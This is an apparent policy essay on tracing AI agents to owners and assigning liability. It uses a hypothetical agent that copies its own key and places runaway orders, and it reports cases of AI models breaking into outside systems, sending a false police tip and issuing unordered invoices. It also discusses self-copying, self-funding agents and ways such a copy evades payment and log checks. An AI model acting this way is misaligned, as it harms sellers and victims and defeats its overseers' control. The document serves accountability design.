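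Payment from a wallet is safer for a seller than an invoice. If the copy had paid for its orders from a wallet, it would have had to stop when the wallet was empty, and the sellers would have kept their money. The import company would have lost the balance, with no bank to ask for a refund. Other victims are worse off. If an anonymous agent rents a server for $5 in stablecoins and uses it to attack a hospital, the hosting company has been paid, but the hospital may have only a wallet address.

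Hadfield and colleagues consider cryptocurrencies a particularly dangerous way for agents to pay, because cryptocurrencies have no real barrier to entry, identity layer, oversight or way to reverse a payment. They also warn that very strict limits on agents' access to ordinary payments could drive them to use cryptocurrencies instead. They therefore suggest that developers train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly authorised it.

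Training a model to refuse to use a cryptocurrency wallet without its owner's permission would cost little, and copies of the model would keep the training, even on an unknown server. It should help stop an agent from turning to cryptocurrency because a card payment failed. It won't stop an owner who orders the agent to use a wallet, and anyone with an open-weight model can train the refusal away. An agent might also mistake a sentence on a web page for its owner's permission, so developers should ask for a signed mandate as proof.

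The line between regulated and unregulated money is also changing. By June 2026 Stripe, Visa and Mastercard were reportedly working on a joint stablecoin platform, according to GLEIF. American regulators have proposed that stablecoin issuers identify their customers, and the largest issuers can already freeze tokens at a given address. A list of approved issuers would work better than training an agent to refuse all blockchain payments, because some of those payments are easier to control than cash.

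### Which checks would have stopped the copy

The sellers in the example shipped their goods on invoice, so no bank saw the orders until the bills were due. Suppose instead that the copy pays with the seventh subagent's card token. On Tuesday the company cancels the subagent's authority to order but forgets about the token, which works until Thursday night. The subagent hasn't spent anything yet. The copy has all the subagent's files and places one $3,000 order a minute.

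| Check | What happens to the copy's orders |
| --- | --- |
| User-Agent label | All pass |
| Signed web request | All pass if the copy has the key; without it, the copy looks like an ordinary visitor |
| Mandate that allows $4,000 per order until Thursday | All pass until Thursday night |
| Card token, with only the company's overall limit of $50,000 | The first 16 pass |
| Company's grant, confirmed by ten-minute credentials | At most 10 pass |
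| Mandate for a single purchase, if the payment company rejects reuse | The first passes |
| Card token with a total limit of $4,000 | The first passes |
| Card token that the company has cancelled | None pass |

The mandate check doesn't detect the withdrawal because the company withdrew its permission in one place while the mandate stayed valid in another. AP2's rules don't spell out a step for checking whether the user has cancelled a mandate, although its credential format can include a link to a cancellation list. The company's software should cancel the grant, the mandate and the token together.

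The copy may also be able to avoid the better checks. If a merchant doesn't support mandates or can't verify a limit, AP2 allows an ordinary checkout instead, where the copy could type in a card number like a human customer. The company should therefore never give its agents a plain card number, and the bank should refuse an agent's token if it arrives without a mandate.

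## Tracing an incident back to an owner

The sellers shipped the copy's 300 orders on invoice. A packaging shop that allows 30 days for payment and then spends a week sending reminders might not start looking for the buyer who owes it $3,000 until day 37. By then the copy has stopped, another customer is using the rented server, and some of the records that could identify the buyer no longer exist.

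He et al. point out that a trace must link the action to an agent and the agent to a legal person. A register supplies only the second link. Evidence of what the agent did has to come from the shops and companies it dealt with.

### The procedure

| Step | Who has the evidence | How long they usually keep it | What opens it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Preserve the records | Sellers, hosts, model companies, payment firms | From a few weeks for many web logs to five years for American banks' payment records | A request, or a preservation demand from the police |
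| 2. Link the action to an agent | The seller, or the host if nobody signed the order | Orders for years, network addresses often for weeks | Nothing for the seller's own records; a subpoena or court order for the host's |
| 3. Link the agent to an owner of record | The registry | No standard period yet | The register's own rules, or a court order |
| 4. Confirm that nobody stole the credential | The owner, its hosts and its model company | Often 30 to 90 days by default | The owner's consent, a lawsuit or a search warrant |
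| 5. Notify the owner and other victims | The registry and the sellers | Contact details for as long as the entry or account is open | Contracts, and data protection law if personal data leaked |
| 6. Suspend the agent | The owner, hosts and payment firms | Cancellation records for as long as the registry keeps the entry | Terms of service, or a court order if the provider refuses |

Preservation comes first because records disappear on a schedule. OpenAI's default for text sent through its API has been up to 30 days, and Amazon's cloud service shows customers 90 days of account activity unless they arrange to store more. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk AI systems, but an agent that buys cardboard boxes isn't one. If a victim notices after *n* days and needs *q* more to send a preservation request, a record is useful only if its holder keeps it for longer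 than

*n* + *q* days.

For the packaging shop that is 37 + 3 = 40 days, so it would miss a 30-day log and catch a 90-day one.

In the United States, a government agency can require a provider to keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again, without going to a judge. The shop has no such power and can only write a letter, or report a fraud and hope that the police send a demand in time. A registry could require hosts and model companies, as a condition of membership, to preserve records whenever the registry forwards a complaint.

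The shop took the order through an interface that requires a delegation chain, so it has a signature from the seventh subagent's key and the two grants behind it. How much this proves depends on what the agent had to sign. He and colleagues describe a range from one signature per session to one per message. The shop needs a signature on the order itself to show that the key's holder approved these boxes at this price, because a session signature shows only that the holder connected to the shop.

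Another seller sold the copy tape through its ordinary web page and has no signature, only a network address, an email address and a delivery address at a freight depot that many importers share. The network address leads to the third provider, which can name a customer if it recorded who was using that address at that minute. American police can get the customer's name and means of payment with a subpoena. A private seller can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena. In England, a court can order a business that innocently became involved in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, under the 1974 precedent *Norwich Pharmacal*.

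The registry can look up the agent's owner for the packaging shop within minutes. It should name the owner on the date of the order, in case the company has since sold the agent. Registers differ in what the shop must show first, and in China only an authority that can compel two agencies can get a name. Registries should keep closed entries at least as long as a creditor can sue, which in England is six years for an ordinary unpaid bill.

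The import company replies that none of its agents ordered any boxes. But according to the third provider's records, somebody rented the server with the seventh subagent's credentials, from the machine where the subagent was running, and the orders began five minutes later. An outside thief could have done this only by first taking over that machine. The subagent more likely copied its own key, and the company can check its log to see whether it did.

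The registry should wait until the other companies have preserved their records before telling the owner about a complaint, because the owner may be the culprit. It should also warn every other seller that accepted the same key. If the incident exposed personal data, British and EU law generally give an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator after learning of it.

On day 37, little is left to suspend except any shop accounts that the copy opened with a password. If the copy were still placing orders, suspension would be the second step. A host's terms of service almost always let it stop an agent, but the host should first save the server's disk and memory, since switching the server off may destroy the best evidence of what was running.

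### Logs that reveal tampering

The import company controls its own log, and may want to delete the line about the rented server. A *tamper-evident log* makes such a deletion visible. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so entry number *i*, with text *e*ᵢ, has the fingerprint

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters, the seventh subagent's log might look like this:

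| Entry | What the subagent did | Fingerprint of the entry before | Fingerprint of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:00, compared prices for boxes | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | 09:10, rented a server at the third provider | 3fa9 | b71c |
| 3 | 09:20, sent a price list to the purchasing agent | b71c | 52e0 |

If the company deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains b71c, which no longer matches any entry's fingerprint. If the company changes "rented a server" to "checked a price" in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the b71c in entry 3.

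The company could get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards, which would make the log consistent but false. To prevent that, someone outside the company needs a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the software sent the latest one to the registry every hour, the company could rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. The registry would learn nothing about the agent's business from a fingerprint like 52e0.

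The log may also reveal the copy. If the copy started with the subagent's files just after entry 2, its first entry would also contain b71c. Two different entries that follow the same one are good evidence that two processes share an identity, provided somebody sees both.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) builds this kind of log into a proposed protocol for agents' traffic. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, and its June version was due to expire on 3 December 2026. The chain starts with a signed document that describes the agent and names its owner. The agent's permanent number is a fingerprint of that document, and the owner's number must lead to a record of a legal identity. Other numbers identify the session, the task, the request, the response, the check that approved or refused the action, the check's verdict, and the action. One signed record holds all of these,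 along with the fingerprint of the agent's previous record.

An investigator could start with one disputed order and work back to the permission behind it, then to the owner. Each record's fingerprint is also sent in a message header, so a seller that saves it has the outside copy needed to prevent the record from being rewritten later.

Hood treats any record that doesn't connect to its predecessor as evidence of forgery or omission. A broken connection is a reasonable ground for investigating, but a server crash can also lose an entry. Selling the agent produces a new document and therefore a new number, which separates the old owner's orders from the new owner's. The registry would have to link the two numbers, or a fault in the agent would seem to disappear after the sale.

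### What a log leaves out

An agent that acts without its identifier leaves no entry under it. Hood's protocol would block a request with no valid agent number, but only at services that use it. The tape seller's web page accepted the copy as an ordinary customer, and even a perfect log at the import company would not contain the tape order.

A thief who uses a stolen key correctly creates the opposite problem. The signature is valid, the grants fit, and every fingerprint matches. The log proves that someone with the key placed the order, so the investigator has to look elsewhere for signs of theft:

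- Did the order come from a machine that the owner has used before?
- Was the real agent doing something else at that moment?
- Had the owner reported the key stolen before the order, or only after the invoice arrived?
- Who received the goods?

There are fewer possibilities to check if the key was in a security chip.

Key theft matters more when tracing incidents than its overall frequency suggests. Suppose agents place 100,000 orders, 100 go unpaid, and thieves placed 20 of those. Stolen keys account for only 0.02% of all orders, but a registry that answered every complaint with the name attached to the key would give the wrong name in 20% of cases. The registry can't accept every claim of theft either, because owners who don't want to pay have a reason to lie. A useful rule would be to record the exact time of each theft report and cancel the key at once, which makes a false report inconvenient.

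### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed through monitoring software that uses AI to separate real warnings from routine noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had revoked the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. Few victims will ever have a better record of what an agent did than Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events, which its AI tools analysed in hours instead of days. The company still didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it.

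OpenAI was investigating what it thought was a separate problem in its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that the two incidents were one. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) also reports that OpenAI made the connection only through this contact.

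OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were involved. According to the statement, OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. That may be true of the breach at OpenAI, but it doesn't explain how anyone connected that breach to Hugging Face.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the activity to 9–13 July. Hugging Face therefore learned the owner's name 11 days after the activity began and four days after disclosing it publicly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days from an attack on 11 July.

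A register would probably not have shortened this by much. OpenAI was testing the models internally, so it had no reason to register them for dealings with outsiders, and the models had no reason to show a registration number while breaking in. OpenAI found that they had also used four accounts on other services. Looking up one of those accounts could have given investigators the name of someone uninvolved in the attack.

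A registry could have helped simply by listing people to ask. If Hugging Face had sent fingerprints of the affected credentials to every large AI developer on 13 July, OpenAI could have searched for them a week before it made the match by accident. It might not have found them, because it didn't yet understand what its agents had done. The method also depends on having few developers to ask and on the responsible one answering honestly.

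### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a killing and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not form submissions.

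Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its test logs on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

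| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident began | 9 July | 18 July |
| Who noticed first | The victim, by 13 July | The developer, on 28 September |
| Victim learned who was responsible | 20 July | 7 October |
| Days from the start to a name | 11 | 81 |

Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to discover the Philadelphia incident. Nobody was looking for an owner during that time, so a register would not have helped. It might have helped earlier, when Claude sent its request to the police tip line. A tip line has to accept anonymous tips from people, but it could ask software to identify itself. If Claude's request had carried a signature that led to Anthropic, the form could have rejected it or notified Anthropic that night. The other nine days passed between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police, and a reporting deadline would have done more than a register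 to shorten that delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases Anthropic found had minimal real-world impact and that the company had notified each government agency involved. It leaves the organisations unnamed, partly at their request. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

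A developer can miss incidents even when it has every record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests, which found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic checked those in August, it found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have found the January case, and an outside victim could not have run any of these searches.

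Regulators can make a developer search. In October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it had made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. It had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute, and opened a six-week call for evidence, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Its director of technology regulation said that agents' autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance. The office can legally demand information, and it can ask several developers the same question without first knowing whose agent caused the harm. But it enforces data protection law, so an unpaid order for cardboard boxes would normally be outside its remit.

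### How to tell whether a register works

The number of registered agents says little about how well a register traces them. Three other measures would be more informative.

The *share of incidents traced* is the number of incidents traced to the correct owner divided by the number of reported incidents. The total has to include incidents in which the order arrived without a number. Otherwise the registry could leave out the tape seller's complaint, count only the packaging shop's, and report a perfect record.

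A registry should measure the *time to a name* from the incident and report the time from the complaint separately. For Philadelphia, the first figure would be 81 days, and there would be no second figure because the police never complained. The registry should publish the slow cases as well as the median, since a victim whose trace takes 100 days may find that every useful log has expired.

The *share of wrong names* is the number of wrong names divided by all the names the registry gives out. It can get worse as the share of incidents traced improves. Suppose two registries each receive 200 complaints:

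| | Cautious registry | Eager registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names given | 150 | 200 |
| Wrong names | 6 | 40 |
| Share of incidents traced correctly | 72% | 80% |
| Share of wrong names | 4% | 20% |

The eager registry identifies 16 more owners than the cautious one, but it also wrongly names 34 more people. The cautious registry is better for most purposes, particularly if sellers cut off a company's agents as soon as a registry names it. When the result is "unknown", the victim also knows to try the bank or the police instead.

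None of these figures covers incidents that nobody notices. A registry could estimate part of that gap with staged incidents, in which testers place orders through agents whose owners they already know, leave the bills unpaid with the sellers' agreement, and record whether anyone notices and which owner is named. Some of the test agents should use stolen keys or show no number. The registry would need many tests, because wrong names should be rare. If *n* independent traces produce no wrong name, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so claiming that fewer than 1% of names are wrong would require around 300 traces without an error.

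## Deciding who answers when the owner is unclear

A trace can end at the right name without settling who has to pay. The sellers' evidence leads to the import company, which replies that it never asked for a copy, that another company trained the model, and that the third provider rented a server to software without telling anyone. All of this may be true. In other cases the trace ends at a company that no longer exists, or at a cryptocurrency wallet.

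### How an owner becomes unclear

There are often several possible defendants, and each blames another. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly advised a bereaved passenger to buy a ticket first and claim a discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Blycha and colleagues cite this case and two American ones against developers. In *Mobley v Workday*, a judge allowed a claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. The Workday ruling only let the claim go ahead, and the OpenAI case has barely begun, so neither yet shows how a court would divide the blame between a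 developer and a deployer.

Ownership can also become unclear when an employee leaves. Otsuka and colleagues note that some organisations run agents on credentials inherited from staff. They cite an analysis of 27 million software accounts and keys, which outnumbered human accounts by 144 to 1. If the employee who set up the purchasing agent resigned, the import company might close her email account but overlook the agent. The company would still be answerable for the agent, because she had set it up on the company's behalf.

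A dissolved company is harder to deal with. In England, its remaining property passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. A creditor usually has six years to ask a court to restore the company, and an agent on a prepaid server could keep placing orders in the meantime.

Private owners can die or lose their keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a fictional technical standard from 2035 under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent in time, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent becomes common property. The paper also describes attacks on this design. Someone could bribe the people who certify deaths and inherit a living person's agents, or an agent could hire people to pose as its heir. A real register could ask each owner to name a successor, but it should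 never transfer an agent because of a reported death alone.

A sale makes ownership unclear when the buyer and seller don't document it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, responsibility is usually clearer, because the developer gives up control and each person who starts an agent with those weights becomes its deployer. Responsibility becomes unclear mainly when the publisher supplies a complete agent, including its instructions and goal, so that the person who starts it decides almost nothing.

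The import company's copy had an owner all along, but the company can argue that it shouldn't have to pay for work it had stopped authorising.

### Agents that pay for their own servers

Some developers advertise agents that need no owner because they earn their own keep. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition such an agent has to meet. Its expected revenue *R* must cover its costs:

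E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

The last term is the money wasted on failed attempts. A host can still stop an agent that meets the condition, so Qu and colleagues also require the agent to move or copy itself between hosts, and to adapt when it loses a source of income.

Conway Research advertises *automaton*, an open-source program for creating agents, with the line "No human operator required," but somebody has to download the program and start each agent. The program stops an agent that cannot pay. Agents can buy computing power with stablecoins from a service called Conway Cloud, and according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, they need no account, identity check or human registration. The service does have an operator. Sigil Wen, who created the project, reports on its page having bought more servers for Conway Cloud, and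 TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) names Wen's company, Extraordinary, as the builder.

Other projects also have people behind them. Spore.fun lets agents issue digital tokens and "give birth" to two new agents once their tokens reach a set value. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that Marvin Tong of Phala Network developed it and that holders of the parent's tokens vote on what the new agents will be like and do. Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes an agent that tops up its own computing credits from a wallet whose keys no human can see. Users' contributions fund the agent, which runs on Secret Network's infrastructure. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a company operated by an AI, though a human opened the accounts and provided a prepaid card.

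An investigator who finds an agent with no clear owner could ask the person who started it, the people who vote on it or the company that runs the servers it runs on. They have different amounts of control over the agent, so a register should record which of them can stop it.

Tests with real money suggest that agents are still bad at supporting themselves. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI models, had three leading models each start five businesses with $1,000 per business. The businesses ran for 77 hours without human help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All of them lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a total loss of $2,742. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is a short time to build a business, so the test is better evidence of how well agents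 can earn money quickly than of what they could earn in a year.

An earlier test had a similar result. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents got $300 each and 72 hours, and earned nothing from customers. They used about $2,800 worth of model calls and spent another $360. If their combined $2,100 had covered these costs, it would have run out after about 48 hours. Two of the agents also sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work nobody had ordered, and the lab had to void the invoices.

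Agents do better in simulations. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where each model ran an online shop for a simulated year, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about 14 times its starting money. But it ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud, and four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Qu and colleagues warn of this gap between benchmarks and real markets, where agents face changing prices, hostile users and platforms that ban automated accounts.

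But an agent doesn't have to make a profit to outlast its owner. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent with $9,000 in its wallet could work for a year without earning anything. Agents may eventually need even less. Zhou and Freeman (2026) write in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices. If an agent did this, there would be no hosting company to ask who owns it.

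### What the law already settles

American law accepted contracts made by machines long before AI agents existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also protects such contracts, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

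Most of the dispute over the copy would be about that condition. The commissioners' comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. But the commissioners assumed a program that stays within its preset instructions, and expected that courts might have to adapt the definition of an electronic agent once software could learn and rewrite its own instructions. The import company could argue that it used the subagent but never the copy.

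The uniform act leaves attribution to other law, but it lets a seller prove attribution by showing that a security procedure worked. The packaging shop has a signed order and two valid grants, which should give it a good case. The tape seller can point only to an email address and a freight depot, so it would have to rely on the third provider's records.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. The section also doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before, and it is doubtful that a host that only rented out a server "used" the AI.

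The import company's obvious remaining defence is that it could not have foreseen the harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that this defence is getting weaker, because the legal test is whether a deployer could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Developers have now published several cases of agents exceeding their instructions. A company that gives an agent spending power and a key it can copy will struggle to argue that runaway orders were unforeseeable.

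The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and a company that substantially changes a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

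The directive wouldn't help the sellers, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for business, and an unpaid invoice isn't damage to property. One of its rules would still be useful in a register. An injured person who can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month.

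In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove carelessness. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's law. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework made for autonomous agents.

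### Default rules a register could apply

A registry could fill part of this gap with a rule that sets in advance who is liable when the evidence is incomplete. Whoever pays under that rule could still recover the money later from the person at fault. A private registry can impose such a rule only on owners, sellers and hosts that agree to it. A legislature would have to enact one to protect a hospital that has never heard of the registry.

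The simplest default is that the owner of record answers for an agent until the registry has accepted a transfer, just as the keeper of a vehicle in Britain stays responsible until the licensing agency has recorded its sale. Someone who sold goods or services to the agent can then make a claim without first tracing its changes of ownership.

Vehicle law supports going further and making the owner pay. In New York, a car's owner is liable for injuries if someone drives it negligently with the owner's permission, and courts presume that permission until the owner proves otherwise. California has a similar statute but caps the amount the owner owes. A car's owner chooses who borrows it, but an agent's owner chooses much more, including its instructions, its spending limit and whether it may start subagents.

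English law is more lenient toward owners. Lending a car doesn't by itself make the owner liable for the driver's negligence, but the owner can be liable if the driver was doing a task for them. Since agents nearly always work on a task for their owner, both approaches would usually hold the same person liable. They might differ over the copy, because the company had already ended the task.

The strongest argument against owner liability comes from car rental. New York's rule once covered rental and leasing companies too, and some carmakers' finance arms stopped leasing cars there. Under the Graves Amendment, which Congress passed in 2005, a rental firm isn't liable for a customer's driving merely because it owns the car, but it is still liable for its own negligence. This seems fair because a rental firm can't watch every customer, although an injured person may lose the only defendant with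 money.

The exemption suits a company that rents out servers, since it often can't see what its customers are running, but it suits a company that rents out complete agents much less well. The second company can read the agent's instructions, see its requests to the model and switch the agent off, whereas a vehicle rental firm normally can't monitor or stop a driver in these ways.

If the register has no usable entry, the next default could be the last verified deployer, meaning the last person whose identity a host, model company or payment firm checked when that person put the agent to work. This would hold responsible a buyer who never reported the sale but opened a cloud account in their own name. It would also, perversely, make people who pass identity checks easier to blame than people who avoid them.

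The host answers for an agent only as a last resort. EU law already shields companies from liability for illegal content they store for others, as long as they don't know about it or act quickly once they do. A company that hosts agents could have the same protection. After a notice from the registry, it would have a short time to suspend the agent and would answer for whatever the agent did after that. The registry would have to screen out false notices before notifying the host.

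A host that can't name its customer should answer from the start, as an EU distributor does. This would give hosts a financial reason to identify the people who rent from them, even in countries without know-your-customer rules for computing power. Hosts would probably pass the cost on or turn away anonymous customers.

For the copy, which placed one $3,000 order a minute for five hours, the defaults work out as follows.

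| Default rule | Who answers for the copy | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of record until a transfer | The import company, because the subagent's grants lead to its entry | $900,000 |
| Owner of record, for permitted use only | The import company, if letting the subagent hold a key it could copy counts as permission; otherwise the sellers bear the loss | $900,000 or nothing |
| Owner of record until it reports losing control | The import company, for orders before its report | $360,000 if it reports after two hours |
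| Last verified deployer | The import company, since nobody verified a later one | $900,000 |
| Host after notice | The third provider, for orders after its time to act has run out | $675,000 if notice comes after one hour and it gets 15 minutes; nothing if notice comes on day 37 |
| Host that can't name its customer | Nobody, because the third provider's records lead to the company | Nothing |

The best combination is probably to hold the owner of record responsible until it reports losing control, and the host responsible once it has ignored a notice. Each would answer for the period in which it could have stopped the orders. The developer isn't in the table because it may know nothing about a particular agent, but the sellers could still sue it if they thought a fault in the model had caused the copying.

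### When the owner is also a victim

Suppose a thief breaks into the import company's computer, takes the purchasing agent's key and orders $900,000 worth of goods. Strict owner liability would bankrupt the company for a crime against it. Even New York doesn't hold car owners liable for a thief's driving, because the thief doesn't have their permission, though an owner who left the key in an unattended car may have to pay.

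The sellers are innocent too, and they had less chance to prevent the loss. They could check only that the signature was valid, whereas the company could have kept the key in a security chip or limited its use. The company also has most of the evidence, since the break-in happened on its machine.

American law on lost debit cards has a reasonable compromise, in which the cardholder pays for some of a thief's spending but far less if they act quickly. A cardholder who reports the loss within two business days of discovering it owes at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and the protection shrinks further if the cardholder ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days.

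A register could limit what an owner owes for an agent's stolen key to the total budget the owner had set for that key, as long as somebody kept a running count of spending. The owner would have to report the theft promptly and hand over its logs. An owner that had set no budget or had deleted its logs would lose the protection. With a budget of $48,000, the import company would lose most of its assets but survive, and sellers would have a reason to check the count before shipping. A private person whose assistant ran on an infected laptop should get a much lower limit, closer to the one for cards.

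### An agent nobody claims

Sometimes every default fails. For example, the owner of record may have dissolved and the last deployer may have used a false name, while the agent is still running on a server that somebody paid for a year in advance.

Abandoned cars raise the same problem. An English council that finds one tries to trace the owner and generally gives them seven days to collect it before selling or scrapping it. For a year after a sale, the owner can claim what is left of the sale price. California law presumes that the last registered owner abandoned the car and makes them pay for its removal unless they can show that they had sold it. The last recorded owner of an abandoned agent should likewise pay for the steps below, if that owner can be found.

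1. *Suspend the agent.* The registry cancels its credentials and the host pauses it, so that its memory survives. If a sudden stop could hurt someone, the host should first find a person to take over the work.
2. *Preserve the evidence.* The host saves the agent's instructions, memory and logs. If these take up 10 gigabytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them for six years costs about $14.
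3. *Look for an owner.* The registry writes to every past owner, deployer and payer it can identify and publishes a notice. Thirty days would be long enough for a company to notice that its purchasing had stopped.
4. *Seize the funds.* A court orders the bank or stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's money, pays victims from it and holds the rest for the owner.
5. *Delete the agent.* The host erases the running software and its keys, and the registry permanently closes the entry.

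Qu and colleagues also want courts to be able to freeze or seize a self-funding agent's money, and to keep the people who enabled it or profited from it liable. How easily an investigator could find those people would probably depend on how the developer arranged the agent's wallets, and Qu and colleagues describe several ways to do so. If the agent sends part of its surplus to its developer, an investigator can follow the payments to someone who benefits. If every copy keeps its own earnings, there may be no such payments to trace. If no human can see the wallet's key, as in the design Autonomys describes, a court may also be unable to move the money, though it can order a stablecoin's issuer to freeze it.

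An abandoned agent should rarely be auctioned, because its memory may contain customers' addresses, supplier prices and passwords, and the buyer would get all of them. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to wild animals, which traditionally belong to whoever captures them. They expect the same rule for agents to create a market in bounties. That rule would also reward people for making a living owner look absent, so a registry should require much stronger evidence to transfer an agent to a new owner than to suspend it.

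Deleting an agent from one server stops it only if it isn't running anywhere else. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-copying agent persists when it starts new instances faster than others can remove them. If it starts three a day and hosts remove two, it gains about 30 instances in a month. Hosts can't stop such an agent one server at a time, but its instances may share a wallet, a model account or a key, and blocking one of those affects them all at once.

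## Making sure someone can pay

Even if a court holds the import company liable for all of the copy's orders, the sellers will still be $840,000 short. A defendant with too little money to pay what a court would award is *judgment-proof*.

The shortage also discourages prevention, because a company that can't lose more than $60,000 has little reason to spend money on preventing a $900,000 loss.

### Why the import company skips the precaution

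Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects an owner's choices. In a simplified version of his model, an owner spends *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident costs *L*, the best choice for everyone together minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

An owner whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* can lose only *A*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and spends too little.

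Suppose the import company's agents have a 2% chance each year of producing a runaway copy. For $5,000 a year the company could halve that chance, perhaps by keeping its agents' keys in security chips.

| | Everyone, including the company | The company alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if a copy runs away | $900,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss per year at 2% | $18,000 | $1,200 |
| Expected loss per year at 1% | $9,000 | $600 |
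| Yearly saving from the precaution | $9,000 | $600 |
| Is that worth $5,000? | Yes | No |

The company declines to pay for the precaution. An owner with assets *A* will pay *c* for a precaution that lowers the probability by *d* only if *d* × *A* is at least *c*. The company would therefore need assets of at least $5,000 / 0.01 = $500,000.

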